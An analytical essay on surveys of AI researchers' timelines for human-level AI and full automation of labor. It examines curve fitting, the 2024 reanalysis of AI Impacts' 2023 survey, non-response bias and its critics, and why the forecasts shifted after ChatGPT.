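Another option is trimming, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. The assumption is that the extremes are mostly mistakes or misunderstandings. In the three-person example, dropping the highest and lowest answers leaves only the middle one. Grace and colleagues used trimmed means to test whether opinion had really changed between 2022 and 2023. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the expected wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years. This is close to the 13-year fall in the headline dates, so the change did not come from a few extreme answers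 or from averaging curves.

### What three answers leave open

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor, often matching two answers closely while missing the third. The 50% answer was never the worst match.

The squared-error rule causes these poor fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The rule treats this error of about ten percentage points as no worse than fitting 60% to an answer of 50%, even though the curve reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000. A different rule, *log loss*, penalizes such errors much more heavily and avoids the worst fits.

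Even a curve that fits the answers perfectly is a poor guide to years far beyond the ones in the question. In the fixed-years format, the median answers for full automation of labor (FAOL) were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve that matches all three to within about half a percentage point reaches 50% after about 158 years. A log-normal curve, another common choice for skewed quantities, fits equally well but reaches 50% after about 229 years.

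This matters much more for FAOL than for HLMI. The HLMI date of 2047 is within the 40 years that the fixed-years respondents considered. The FAOL date of 2116 is 43 years later than the last year anyone in that format was asked about, so for half of the respondents it depends on extending a curve. The 90% date for HLMI also depends on extending a curve for those respondents. Adamczewski tried several other families of curves and the combined forecasts hardly moved, though this test can't establish what respondents would have said about 2116. He suspects the forecasts were stable because most of the individual fits were adequate, but writes that he does not fully understand it.

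People who answer "never" pose a further problem, because a gamma curve always approaches 100%. The curve for someone who sees a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist should level off at 70%. In 2022 Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with the largest number that any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they replaced it with 100 million years. If a person answers 20 years for 10%, 50 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, the best-fitting gamma curve matches the first two answers but passes 90% after about 100 years, so it doesn't reflect the "never".

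Someone who answers "never" at all three probability levels pulls the average down, because their probability is practically zero in every year on the chart. The probability for 2047 is the same whether "never" is counted as 10,000 years or 100 million, and Grace and colleagues report that their results did not depend on the number they chose. That choice would matter a great deal if they averaged years instead of probabilities. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70 years. If each "never" counts as 100 million years, fewer than one per hundred respondents is enough to produce a mean that large.

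### The reanalysis of December 2024

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who co-wrote the original paper, announced it in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and credited Adamczewski with both the report and its new code.

The old code was a collection of notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski replaced it with a tested, open-source program that lets anyone repeat the analysis with different choices. He also replaced the gamma distribution with "flexible" curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. The method for generating these curves is proprietary, but the fitted curves for the survey are public.

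His other two changes were to use medians instead of averages and to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. More people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
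| HLMI and FAOL combined, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date for FAOL in this table is six years earlier than the 2116 date Grace and colleagues published, although Adamczewski followed their method.

Almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the FAOL answers. When Adamczewski applied his method to each question separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones. An online post about the report was titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The title is fair for readers who had heard only the HLMI date, but the reanalysis did not find that researchers expected HLMI any later than AI Impacts had reported. AI Impacts had acknowledged two years earlier, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), that its headline "biasedly" left out the FAOL data.

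The switch to medians explains why the new range is so narrow. The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either original forecast, because the median gives no extra weight to people who expect an extremely long wait. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that medians are an improvement, and he calls the original averaging a reasonable option. He is much more confident about the flexible curves, but they made little difference.

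He gives a 50% date in his results but recommends against reducing them to that year. For a one-sentence summary, he suggests saying that automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. A single year also looks more exact than it is. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's estimate of 37 years as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later reported the same estimate as 2060.

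AI Impacts planned to use the new code for later surveys. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has since reported results from its fourth survey, conducted in 2024. A later headline date is comparable with 2047 only if both come from the same question and the same method of combining answers.

### A narrow band and a wide range of opinion

The charts in the 2023 paper show a shaded band around the averaged curve, and it is thinner than the band for 2022. Grace and colleagues explain in their caption that the band shrank because more people took part, and they warn against taking it as a sign that researchers had come to agree.

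The band is a 95% *confidence interval* for the average. To calculate one by the bootstrap method, researchers draw 1,714 responses at random from the 1,714 they have, allowing repeats, and average the curves again. They do this many times, and the band covers the middle 95% of the averages. It shows how much the average might have differed if other people from the same population had happened to respond.

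Such a band narrows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of respondents. The HLMI question had 461 usable responses in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, about 3.7 times as many, so the 2023 band should be about half as wide if opinions are as scattered as before.

The confidence interval around the average would be narrow even if respondents disagreed as much as possible. Suppose half of the 1,714 respondents were certain that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist by 2047 and the other half were certain it would not. The average would be 50%, and the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 2.4 percentage points on either side. With 461 respondents, it would extend about 4.6 points.

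To show how much respondents disagree, a chart has to represent their individual curves. The original charts showed a small random selection of them. Adamczewski instead shades the area that contains the middle half of all the curves. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, that area runs from a probability of 1% to 60%, with a quarter of the curves below it and a quarter above. For 2103, it runs from 25% to 100%. He did not shade the area containing 95% of the curves because it would have covered almost the entire chart.

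Some of this spread comes from the questions, since Adamczewski combined respondents who had seen different milestones and different answer formats. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. Surveying more people would measure the gap between the two answer formats more precisely, but it would not solve that problem.

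## Who is asked, who answers and whether it matters

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not answer its survey. If people who reply to a survey think differently from those who don't, the results suffer from *participation bias*, however well the organizers word the questions and combine the answers. The invitation list can also skew the results, because it leaves out people who know a great deal about AI.

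### Drawing a sample from conference authors

No register of AI researchers exists, so survey organizers have to build their own list. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before at five conferences and in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them and wrote to them all.

Inviting people based on where they have published prevents the organizers from hand-picking people who agree with them, and anyone can check the choice of venues. But a student with one co-authored paper gets the same invitation as the head of a laboratory, and their answers count equally. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

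The list leaves out many of the people who build the most advanced systems. Company researchers drop off it when they stop publishing, and engineers who keep large training runs going may never have been on it. The absence of these company staff probably makes the survey's dates later. The list also leaves out specialists who publish only at conferences on computer vision, language or robotics, and most economists who study automation. Everyone on the list has chosen to work on AI, and people who thought it a dead end are unlikely to have written papers for these venues. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. The shortage of skeptics probably makes the survey's dates earlier.

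O'Donovan and colleagues drew on a wider group for their 2024 survey about researchers' worries. They took 43,325 AI papers posted over about four years on the online archive arXiv, identified 165,226 authors and wrote to a random sample of 99,516. The list included social scientists who study AI and people in other sciences who use it as a tool. They chose arXiv partly because people in companies and the public sector post papers there, but 77% of those who replied worked at universities or research organizations.

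### Who replied

In 2023, AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The rate was 17% in 2022. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and about 10% could be expected for lists of more than 20,000 people. The AI Impacts rates are ordinary by that standard, but the samples could still be biased.

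Published response rates are hard to compare because organizers count differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for their survey, while AI Impacts' October 2025 methodology FAQ gives 4% for the same survey. The 7.6% includes all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, and the 4% includes only the 4,260 whose answers the researchers used. Counting everyone who finished gives 5.3%. Calculated the same way, with undeliverable addresses included, the rate for AI Impacts' 2023 survey is 13%.

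Payment probably explains part of the difference, since O'Donovan and colleagues offered none. AI Impacts reports that it tested its $50 reward before the main survey by offering it to 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003, both groups chosen at random. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. In 2022, the first email drew replies from 8% or 9% of recipients, depending on the version, and several reminders raised the total to about 17%. Payments and reminders reduce bias if they bring in people who have no particular interest in the subject.

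The team also tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks. However, it gave some of the organizers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could find out more.

People leaving partway through can also bias a survey. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished, compared with 73% in 2022. The early departures in 2022 seem to have had little effect on the timeline questions. In both years, 62% of respondents gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while 27% in 2022 and 28% in 2023 gave usable answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). If the organizers assigned the questions in the same proportions each time, most people who left in 2022 did so after giving their dates. In 2023, an average of 96% of those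 who saw a question answered it. The most skipped question, which about 10% skipped, asked how many years it would take for the job of AI researcher to become automatable.

### How different the silent 85% would have to be

Suppose that everyone on the list had answered. The average probability for HLMI by 2047 would then be

0.15 × (respondents' average) + 0.85 × (non-respondents' average).

The respondents' average is 50%. If the researchers who didn't respond would have averaged 40%, the average for both groups would be 41.5%, and at 60% it would be 58.5%. Non-respondents would have to differ from respondents by only about 12 percentage points to move the result by ten. Near 2047 the published curve rises by half a point to two points a year, so a ten-point error corresponds to roughly 5 to 20 years.

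With this response rate, the true average could be anywhere from 7.5% (if all the researchers who didn't respond would have said 0%) to 92.5% (if they all would have said 100%).

But a 12-point difference would need a strong cause. In a hypothetical group of 1,200 researchers, 400 expect HLMI early and give it an 80% chance by 2047, while 800 expect it late and give it 20%, so the true average is 40%. A survey would find 50% only if both camps sent the same number of replies, for example 90 each. The response rate would then be 15% overall, but 22.5% in the early camp and 11.25% in the late camp, so researchers who expect HLMI early would have to be twice as likely to reply.

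The survey doesn't seem to have attracted mainly enthusiasts, though an invitation about the future of AI may well appeal more to people who expect that future to be dramatic. When AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the timing of HLMI, only 7.6% chose the top answer, "a great deal." Even if all of them had given HLMI a 100% chance by 2047, removing them would lower the average only from 50% to 46%. Of the 671 respondents who said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% answered "a lot." If most respondents expected HLMI unusually early, more of them would presumably have reported strong disagreement, although people tend to overestimate how widely others share their views.

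Neither result rules out a milder tendency for people who expect HLMI soon to be a little more willing to answer questions about it, even if they have no particular interest in the subject.

### The criticisms from Scientific American

The median respondent to the 2023 survey gave a 5% probability to an outcome as bad as human extinction, a figure that made headlines in January 2024. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the survey's slant, its funding and the kind of people likely to answer. Katja Grace of AI Impacts responded in the article and later, at greater length, in the FAQ.

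Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher believes. He is right about the questions on the consequences of HLMI, but the timeline questions don't make that assumption. A skeptic can answer them with "never" or 0%, so Dietterich's criticism has little direct bearing on the dates.

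Dietterich read the questions and then declined to take part. If many skeptics did the same, the survey's dates would be too early. Grace and colleagues report that 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing, while 2,778 answered at least one question. If all 492 would have given HLMI no chance by 2047, including them would lower the average from 50% to about 42%. The real effect must be much smaller, since people close a questionnaire for many reasons. Grace adds that these people could see at most three pages of questions, and that extinction came up only on the third.

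Others may have stayed away without opening the survey. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining, and only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected such research to cause, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace infers that such motives might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely. If 10% of the 85% who didn't respond would have averaged 20 points less than everyone else, the overall average would fall by about two points. Twelve volunteers are far too few to support any estimate, but only a much larger boycott would change the forecast substantially.

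People concerned about AI catastrophe may also have been more likely to answer. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably responded at a higher rate, but she argues that they are too few to matter. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn about AI, so alarmed volunteers probably did not produce the 5% figure.

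The paper is less clear about whether people who had thought more were gloomier. One table in its appendix shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance. Another puts the median for respondents who had thought more at 5%. If the tables describe the same people, they cannot both be right. The FAQ also doesn't extend Grace's check to dates. The anonymized answers are public, so it would be easy to compare the HLMI forecasts of people who had and had not thought about its timing. That comparison would show more about bias in the 2047 date than any of the checks on risk.

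The complaint about funding concerns effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has made preventing AI catastrophe one of its priorities. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and Scientific American also lists Effective Altruism Funds among AI Impacts' backers. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any particular funder. She also finds it odd to think her team would spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then deliberately introduce it.

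This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that someone manipulated the results. The team also registered its 2023 survey and analysis plan in advance and published the questions and data, so tampering would be hard to hide. But funders can influence research without asking for a particular answer if they support people who already find certain questions important. A different group with the same budget might have asked less about extinction and more about jobs. That part of the criticism still stands, although it applies more to the survey's choice of topics than to when respondents expect HLMI.

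Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she usually does with unsolicited requests for work. She suspected that other busy senior people would do the same, leaving a younger group of respondents. The bias checks support her suspicion, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list. She also pointed out that the list omitted AI ethics conferences such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. AI Impacts has not added them, but they are much smaller than the machine learning conferences, so including their authors could hardly change an average over thousands of people.

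Dietterich doubted that most respondents carried out a careful analysis, and noted that nobody asked them to back up their predictions. No sampling method can fix that. Grace lists non-response bias among the survey's remaining weaknesses and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to test for it. If people who reply only for $300 gave the same dates as those who reply for $50, reluctance to answer would probably have little to do with opinion. A cheaper test would compare people who answered the first email with those who needed four reminders, since the latecomers presumably resemble the people who never replied.

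### Differences between groups

To look for bias more directly, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who had not, and looked up public information about them. They then checked whether the groups that responded less often also had different opinions.

| Group | Representation among respondents | HLMI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common as among non-respondents | No separate date in the paper |
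| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | No separate date in the paper; less extreme expectations about whether the outcome will be good or bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as average | No significant difference by number of citations |
| Researchers from Asia | 84% as likely to reply as average | 11 years earlier, for those with undergraduate degrees from Asia |

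Differences in response rates between groups distort a survey's result only if the groups also disagree, and even then the distortion is often small. Of the respondents whose HLMI forecasts Grace and colleagues sorted by region, 39% had studied in Asia as undergraduates. If such people were 84% as likely as average to reply, they made up about 46% of those asked. With an 11-year difference between the groups' forecasts, raising their share from 39% to 46% would bring the HLMI date forward by less than a year.

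A similar calculation works for industry, where the gap in participation was largest. If a quarter of the non-respondents worked in industry, and industry researchers expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics, giving industry its proper weight would again move the date by less than a year. These corrections are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show whether, within each group, the people who expected HLMI soon were more willing to answer.

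Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016 the Asian group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while the North American group gave it an even chance within 74 years. Nobody has explained the gap. The survey recorded where people had studied, which may differ from where they now work, so the cause could be education, the wider culture's attitude to technology, or how people interpret a question in English. The headline date therefore depends partly on who is in the field. At the 2023 difference of 11 years, each ten-percentage-point rise in the Asian-educated share of respondents would bring the date about a year closer, even if no individual had changed their mind.

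Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in HLMI forecasts by seniority, whether they measured it by citations or by years in the field. But they could easily have missed a gap of several years between junior and senior researchers. They had seniority data for only about 200 respondents, whom they divided into quarters of about 55 people. In a group that small, the average probability for a given year could be off by as much as 13 percentage points if opinion is sharply divided.

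Forecasts differed little by publication venue. Researchers who had published at the two conferences covered by the 2022 survey and those who had published only at the venues added in 2023 gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that were three months apart. Their dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) were about six years apart, which is small relative to the forecast wait of 93 years.

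### A sample of people chosen for their concern

Surveys get very different results when their organizers seek out people with a shared outlook. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, surveyed attendees before the meeting. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. The question defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers had adopted it.

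The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. Half of the 59 answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045, which is still earlier than AI Impacts' 2047. A separate question asked for the year with a 25% chance, and the median of its 48 answers was 2030.

Part of the gap between 2033 and 2047 comes from differences in method. All the attendees answered in the fixed-probabilities format, and in that format AI Impacts' median respondent in 2023 put the 50% mark at 2043, which leaves a gap of ten years. The attendees were also asked about an easier milestone, 90% of roles rather than every task, and had seen more than two further years of progress. The rest of the gap could be due to the choice of people, but we can't tell from the two surveys how much of it is.

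Such a group is likely to give early dates, because people who think AGI is a century away rarely devote their careers to preventing an AI catastrophe, and those who do are more likely to be invited. The organizers described the respondents as self-selected in connection with their estimates of existential risk, which had a median of 25% by 2100. The respondents may also be better informed than a typical conference author, having considered the question for years. A survey of this group alone cannot show how much its dates reflect that knowledge and how much they reflect a shared opinion that the selection also favors.

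The narrow range of dates is weak evidence that the dates are right, because the attendees read many of the same essays and discuss timelines with one another. Their 59 answers contain much less independent information than answers from 59 strangers would. The answers are useful as a record of what the leaders of one community believe, and those beliefs may influence where its money goes.

### People inside the laboratories

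Staff at the leading AI laboratories, like the heads of their companies, see new systems early and have a financial stake in AI's success. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend skepticism toward people who assess a technology in which they have such a stake. Drawing on research on earlier technologies, they add that the people closest to the work tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed.

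The available evidence on company staff does not fit that pattern well. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of the AI company Anthropic with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff, but only 39% of the public, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

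Anthropic published the study, and people who doubt that AI will progress quickly are less likely to apply for jobs there. But of the staff who used AI at work, 59% said that it let them finish a task in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the public. That experience gives them grounds for expecting more, so their forecasts are not simply advertising. The comparison doesn't show how much inside knowledge matters, because the other group was the general public. Finding out would require asking academic AI researchers the same questions.

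Commercial interest would also be an incomplete explanation. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that work. People who only wanted to raise the value of their shares would be unlikely to ask for a way to slow their own industry, although warnings about a product's power can also make it look impressive. The statement is a flawed measure of opinion because it doesn't show how many colleagues disagreed or never saw it.

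Enthusiasm for AI and belief in AGI are also correlated outside the companies. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that, in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favor developing AI quickly and to see more benefits than risks. A sample with too many enthusiasts will therefore probably also have too many believers in AGI.

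Adding laboratory staff to the AI Impacts list would not change its headline date much. If they made up 5% of the enlarged sample and gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047, the average for that year would rise from 50% to 52%. They would change the date much only if the organizers gave their answers extra weight. That would suit a survey meant to produce the best forecast, but not one meant to describe the profession, and the right weight would depend on how accurate laboratory staff had been. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months AI experts had expected too little progress and company leaders slightly too much. However, company leaders are a small and unusual part of the workforce, so their record may not carry over to the researchers and engineers they employ.

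## How far the expected date of AGI has moved

The date by which AI researchers expected human-level AI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next 14 months. AI Impacts' surveys are the best evidence of this, because the group asked almost the same questions each time and polled researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Years away | 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) | Years away |
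|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved less, from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey.

The FAOL forecast, always decades later than the one for HLMI, moved 28 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2136 to 2164, and then 48 years earlier in 2023, to 2116. Researchers may really have come to expect FAOL later by 2022, but the date of 2164 deserves little weight because only about 200 people gave usable FAOL answers that year and the date depends heavily on how the analysts extended the curves. Between 2016 and 2023, the FAOL forecast moved 20 years earlier and the HLMI forecast moved 14 years earlier.

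### Dates and waits

A forecast date is the survey year plus the expected wait, so it stays the same only if the wait shrinks by one year every year. If researchers in 2022 had repeated the 2016 answer of 45 years, the HLMI date would have moved from 2061 to 2067.

The expected wait for HLMI fell by eight years between 2016 and 2022. Six years had passed, so the expected date hardly changed. Researchers with such forecasts had seen about as much progress as they expected. From 2022 to 2023, the wait fell by 13 years although little more than one year had passed, so nearly all of that fall reflects a change in the forecasts.

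If researchers had learned nothing between the two surveys except that HLMI had not arrived, their 50% date would have moved slightly later rather than earlier. For example, a respondent in 2022 might have given HLMI a 2% chance of arriving before the next survey. When it failed to arrive, the respondent would have had to drop that 2% and rescale the rest. The new 50% date would be the year in which the old forecast reached 51%, because (51 − 2) / (100 − 2) is 50%. The 2022 forecast rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year between 2029 and 2060, so the date would move later by less than a year.

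The expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, a drop of about 35% in both cases. Grace and colleagues summarize the change in expected dates as 13 to 48 years, depending on the question, but it may be more informative to say that researchers cut their estimates of the wait by about a third.

### Specific tasks moved much less

Forecasts for narrower tasks changed far less than the forecast for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. On average, the date at which a task had a 50% chance of being feasible moved one year earlier. The caption to the chart of these results somewhat overstates this change by describing "many AI milestones" as having moved "substantially earlier."

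A split of 21 to 11 could be luck. If each task were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The average shift of one year is stronger evidence, because the changes had a standard deviation of two years and chance alone would rarely produce an average that large across 32 tasks. The changes for individual tasks are less certain, because each 2022 estimate combines far fewer answers than the roughly 250 behind each 2023 estimate.

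Forecasts for the tasks moved less than the forecast for HLMI partly because the tasks were expected sooner to begin with. In 2023, respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. A forecast of 2032 made in 2022 cannot move 13 years earlier, because that date would already have passed. If it moved one year earlier in the 2023 survey, to 2031, the wait would have fallen from ten years to eight, or by 20%. The wait for HLMI fell by 35%, which is less than twice as much, although its date moved 13 times as far.

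The comparison with 2016 seems to show the opposite trend. Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and find that 15 had moved later and three earlier. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Respondents also gave later dates than in 2016 for automating the work of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, but not that of AI researchers.

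Some of this pattern would appear even if progress after 2016 had not disappointed researchers, because AI Impacts kept the 2016 tasks in the questionnaire whether or not AI could already do them. Suppose researchers in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2020, and a laboratory managed it in 2019. A respondent in 2023 could not answer "2019", because the earliest possible answer was zero years, which counts as 2023. In the format that asks for probabilities by set years, the respondent could only put 100% for ten years and beyond, and the fitted curve may reach 50% at any point within those ten years. The forecast would then appear to have moved from 2020 to 2023 or later, although AI could do the task a year earlier than expected.

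If no laboratory had managed the task, the forecast would also have had to move later, because 2020 had passed. A near-term forecast therefore tends to move later over seven years whether it was too optimistic or too pessimistic. This hardly affects forecasts for the 2060s. It also affects the comparison between 2022 and 2023 less, although it may account for some of the 11 tasks that moved later. The 15 tasks are therefore weak evidence that researchers became more pessimistic, and weak evidence against the earlier HLMI date.

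### Whether the respondents changed

The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two. If researchers from the added venues expected AGI earlier than the others did, the survey's expected date could have moved without anyone changing their mind.

Surveying researchers from more conferences was not the main cause. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at the original two conferences, and their forecasts were close to everyone else's. Using their answers alone would change the 2023 HLMI date by only a month or two. It would change the FAOL date by two or three years, whereas that date moved 48 years earlier.

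Changes in where respondents had studied could not explain the shift either. Even if everyone in one survey had studied in North America and everyone in the next had studied in Asia, the expected date would have moved by only about 11 years.

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means, to check whether the shift could be due to chance differences in who was sampled. If the two populations had the same average, a difference as large as the one for HLMI would occur in about one in 10,000 surveys, and one as large as that for FAOL in about one in 190.

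The test covers only the half of respondents who gave years for set probabilities. A cruder check is possible for the other half, who gave probabilities for set years. In 2023, they put the 50% mark for HLMI 34 years away. That is shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022, even though asking for probabilities produces later forecasts than asking for years.

The test compares how long respondents expected to wait, so the 14 months between the surveys account for about one year of the difference. That matters little for HLMI, where the trimmed average fell by 12.5 years. The different treatment of "never" didn't cause the shift either, because AI Impacts replaced it with a larger number in 2023 than in 2022, which could only have made the 2023 survey's date later.

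A change in who chose to reply is harder to exclude, because a significance test cannot detect it. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI roughly a 35% chance by 2047, compared with 50% in the 2023 forecast. If some researchers put that chance at 80% and the rest put it at 20%, an average of 35% would mean that a quarter of the replies came from the first group, and an average of 50% would mean that half did. For that shift to happen without anyone changing their mind, the first group's likelihood of replying would have had to triple relative to the second group's. Publicity about AI may have attracted some enthusiasts in 2023, but an effect that large is implausible, and the overall response rate fell slightly, from 17% to 15%.

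The most likely explanation is that opinion in the field changed. AI Impacts did not publish a comparison of the same individuals in 2022 and 2023, so the surveys do not show whether most researchers shortened their estimates somewhat or a minority shortened theirs drastically.

### What ChatGPT may have done

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, between the earlier survey, which closed on August 3, 2022, and the next one, which opened on October 5, 2023. ChatGPT is therefore an obvious possible cause of the shift, but AI Impacts did not ask people why they held their views. Grace and colleagues mention the release only as part of an eventful year, along with two widely publicized open letters on AI safety and the first moves by governments to regulate AI.

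Researchers may have changed their forecasts because of what they learned from ChatGPT and the systems that followed, for instance that a single model could handle a much wider range of tasks than they had thought. If so, the new date is better informed than the old one. The forecasts may instead have changed because the publicity made short timelines seem more respectable, or made AI's successes easier to recall than its failures, and then the new date may be no better than the old one.

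If researchers had seen progress speed up in their own areas, more of them should have reported it. AI Impacts asks whether progress in a respondent's area was faster in the first or second half of their time there. The share choosing the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The rise of four points after ChatGPT is small, and the share was highest in 2016, when the expected date of HLMI was latest. But half of the respondents had worked in their area for five years or more, so many were comparing periods of several years, and a single remarkable year might not have changed their answer.

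Other answers in the survey suggest indirectly that a reassessment of how fast AI could advance explains the earlier dates better than a general wave of excitement or alarm does. People caught up in the headlines would presumably have become more fearful of AI, or more hopeful about it, as well as expecting it sooner. Instead, respondents' expectations about its consequences became slightly less extreme. The average probability they gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

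Later surveys offer a better test of whether publicity caused the change. If it did, the date should have drifted back toward 2060 as people got used to the technology. If researchers had learned something lasting, the date should have stayed near 2047 or moved earlier as AI improved.

### The search for a newer date

The fourth AI Impacts survey, from 2024, is the natural candidate for a like-for-like comparison with 2023. Its results have come out since July 2025, when Katja Grace wrote that they "should be out soon" in reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a question from AlexChalk (2025). However, the survey took place too early to capture researchers' reactions to the advances of 2025 and 2026.

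*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) still cites the 2023 survey's date of 2047 as evidence that AGI may be well on its way. It attributes the forecast to 2,778 "leading experts" and describes the milestone as outperforming people on nearly all tasks. But 1,714 people supplied the HLMI forecasts, many of them early in their careers, and the question was about every task. Readers could also easily mistake the three-year-old forecast for current opinion.

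The newer surveys differ in their questions and respondents. In the AAAI panel's survey, published in 2025, 76% of respondents thought that *scaling* up current approaches (building larger models with more data and computing power) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Skeptics can reasonably cite this result against the claim that bigger models alone will be enough. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a researcher may expect scaling to fail and still expect someone to find a better method within ten years. "Unlikely" also covers a range of probabilities. A researcher who gives scaling a 30% chance of success might well choose that answer, even though 30% is high for something so consequential.

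"Current approaches" has also become harder to define, because developers keep changing how they train models and how much computing the models use to answer a question. If AGI came from a system that combined larger models with several such changes, some respondents would say that scaling had worked and others that it had not. The AAAI result therefore does not contradict the 2047 forecast or show whether that date has since moved.

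### LEAP's forecast for AGI

The most detailed recent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they expected this to happen if it did.

For this question, AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation," with people's performance in 2025 as the standard. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it must cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor."

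The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. That range describes how unsure the typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree with one another, which could be much more. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability, with a median year of 2047. The institute did not publish an AGI date for the public alongside these figures.

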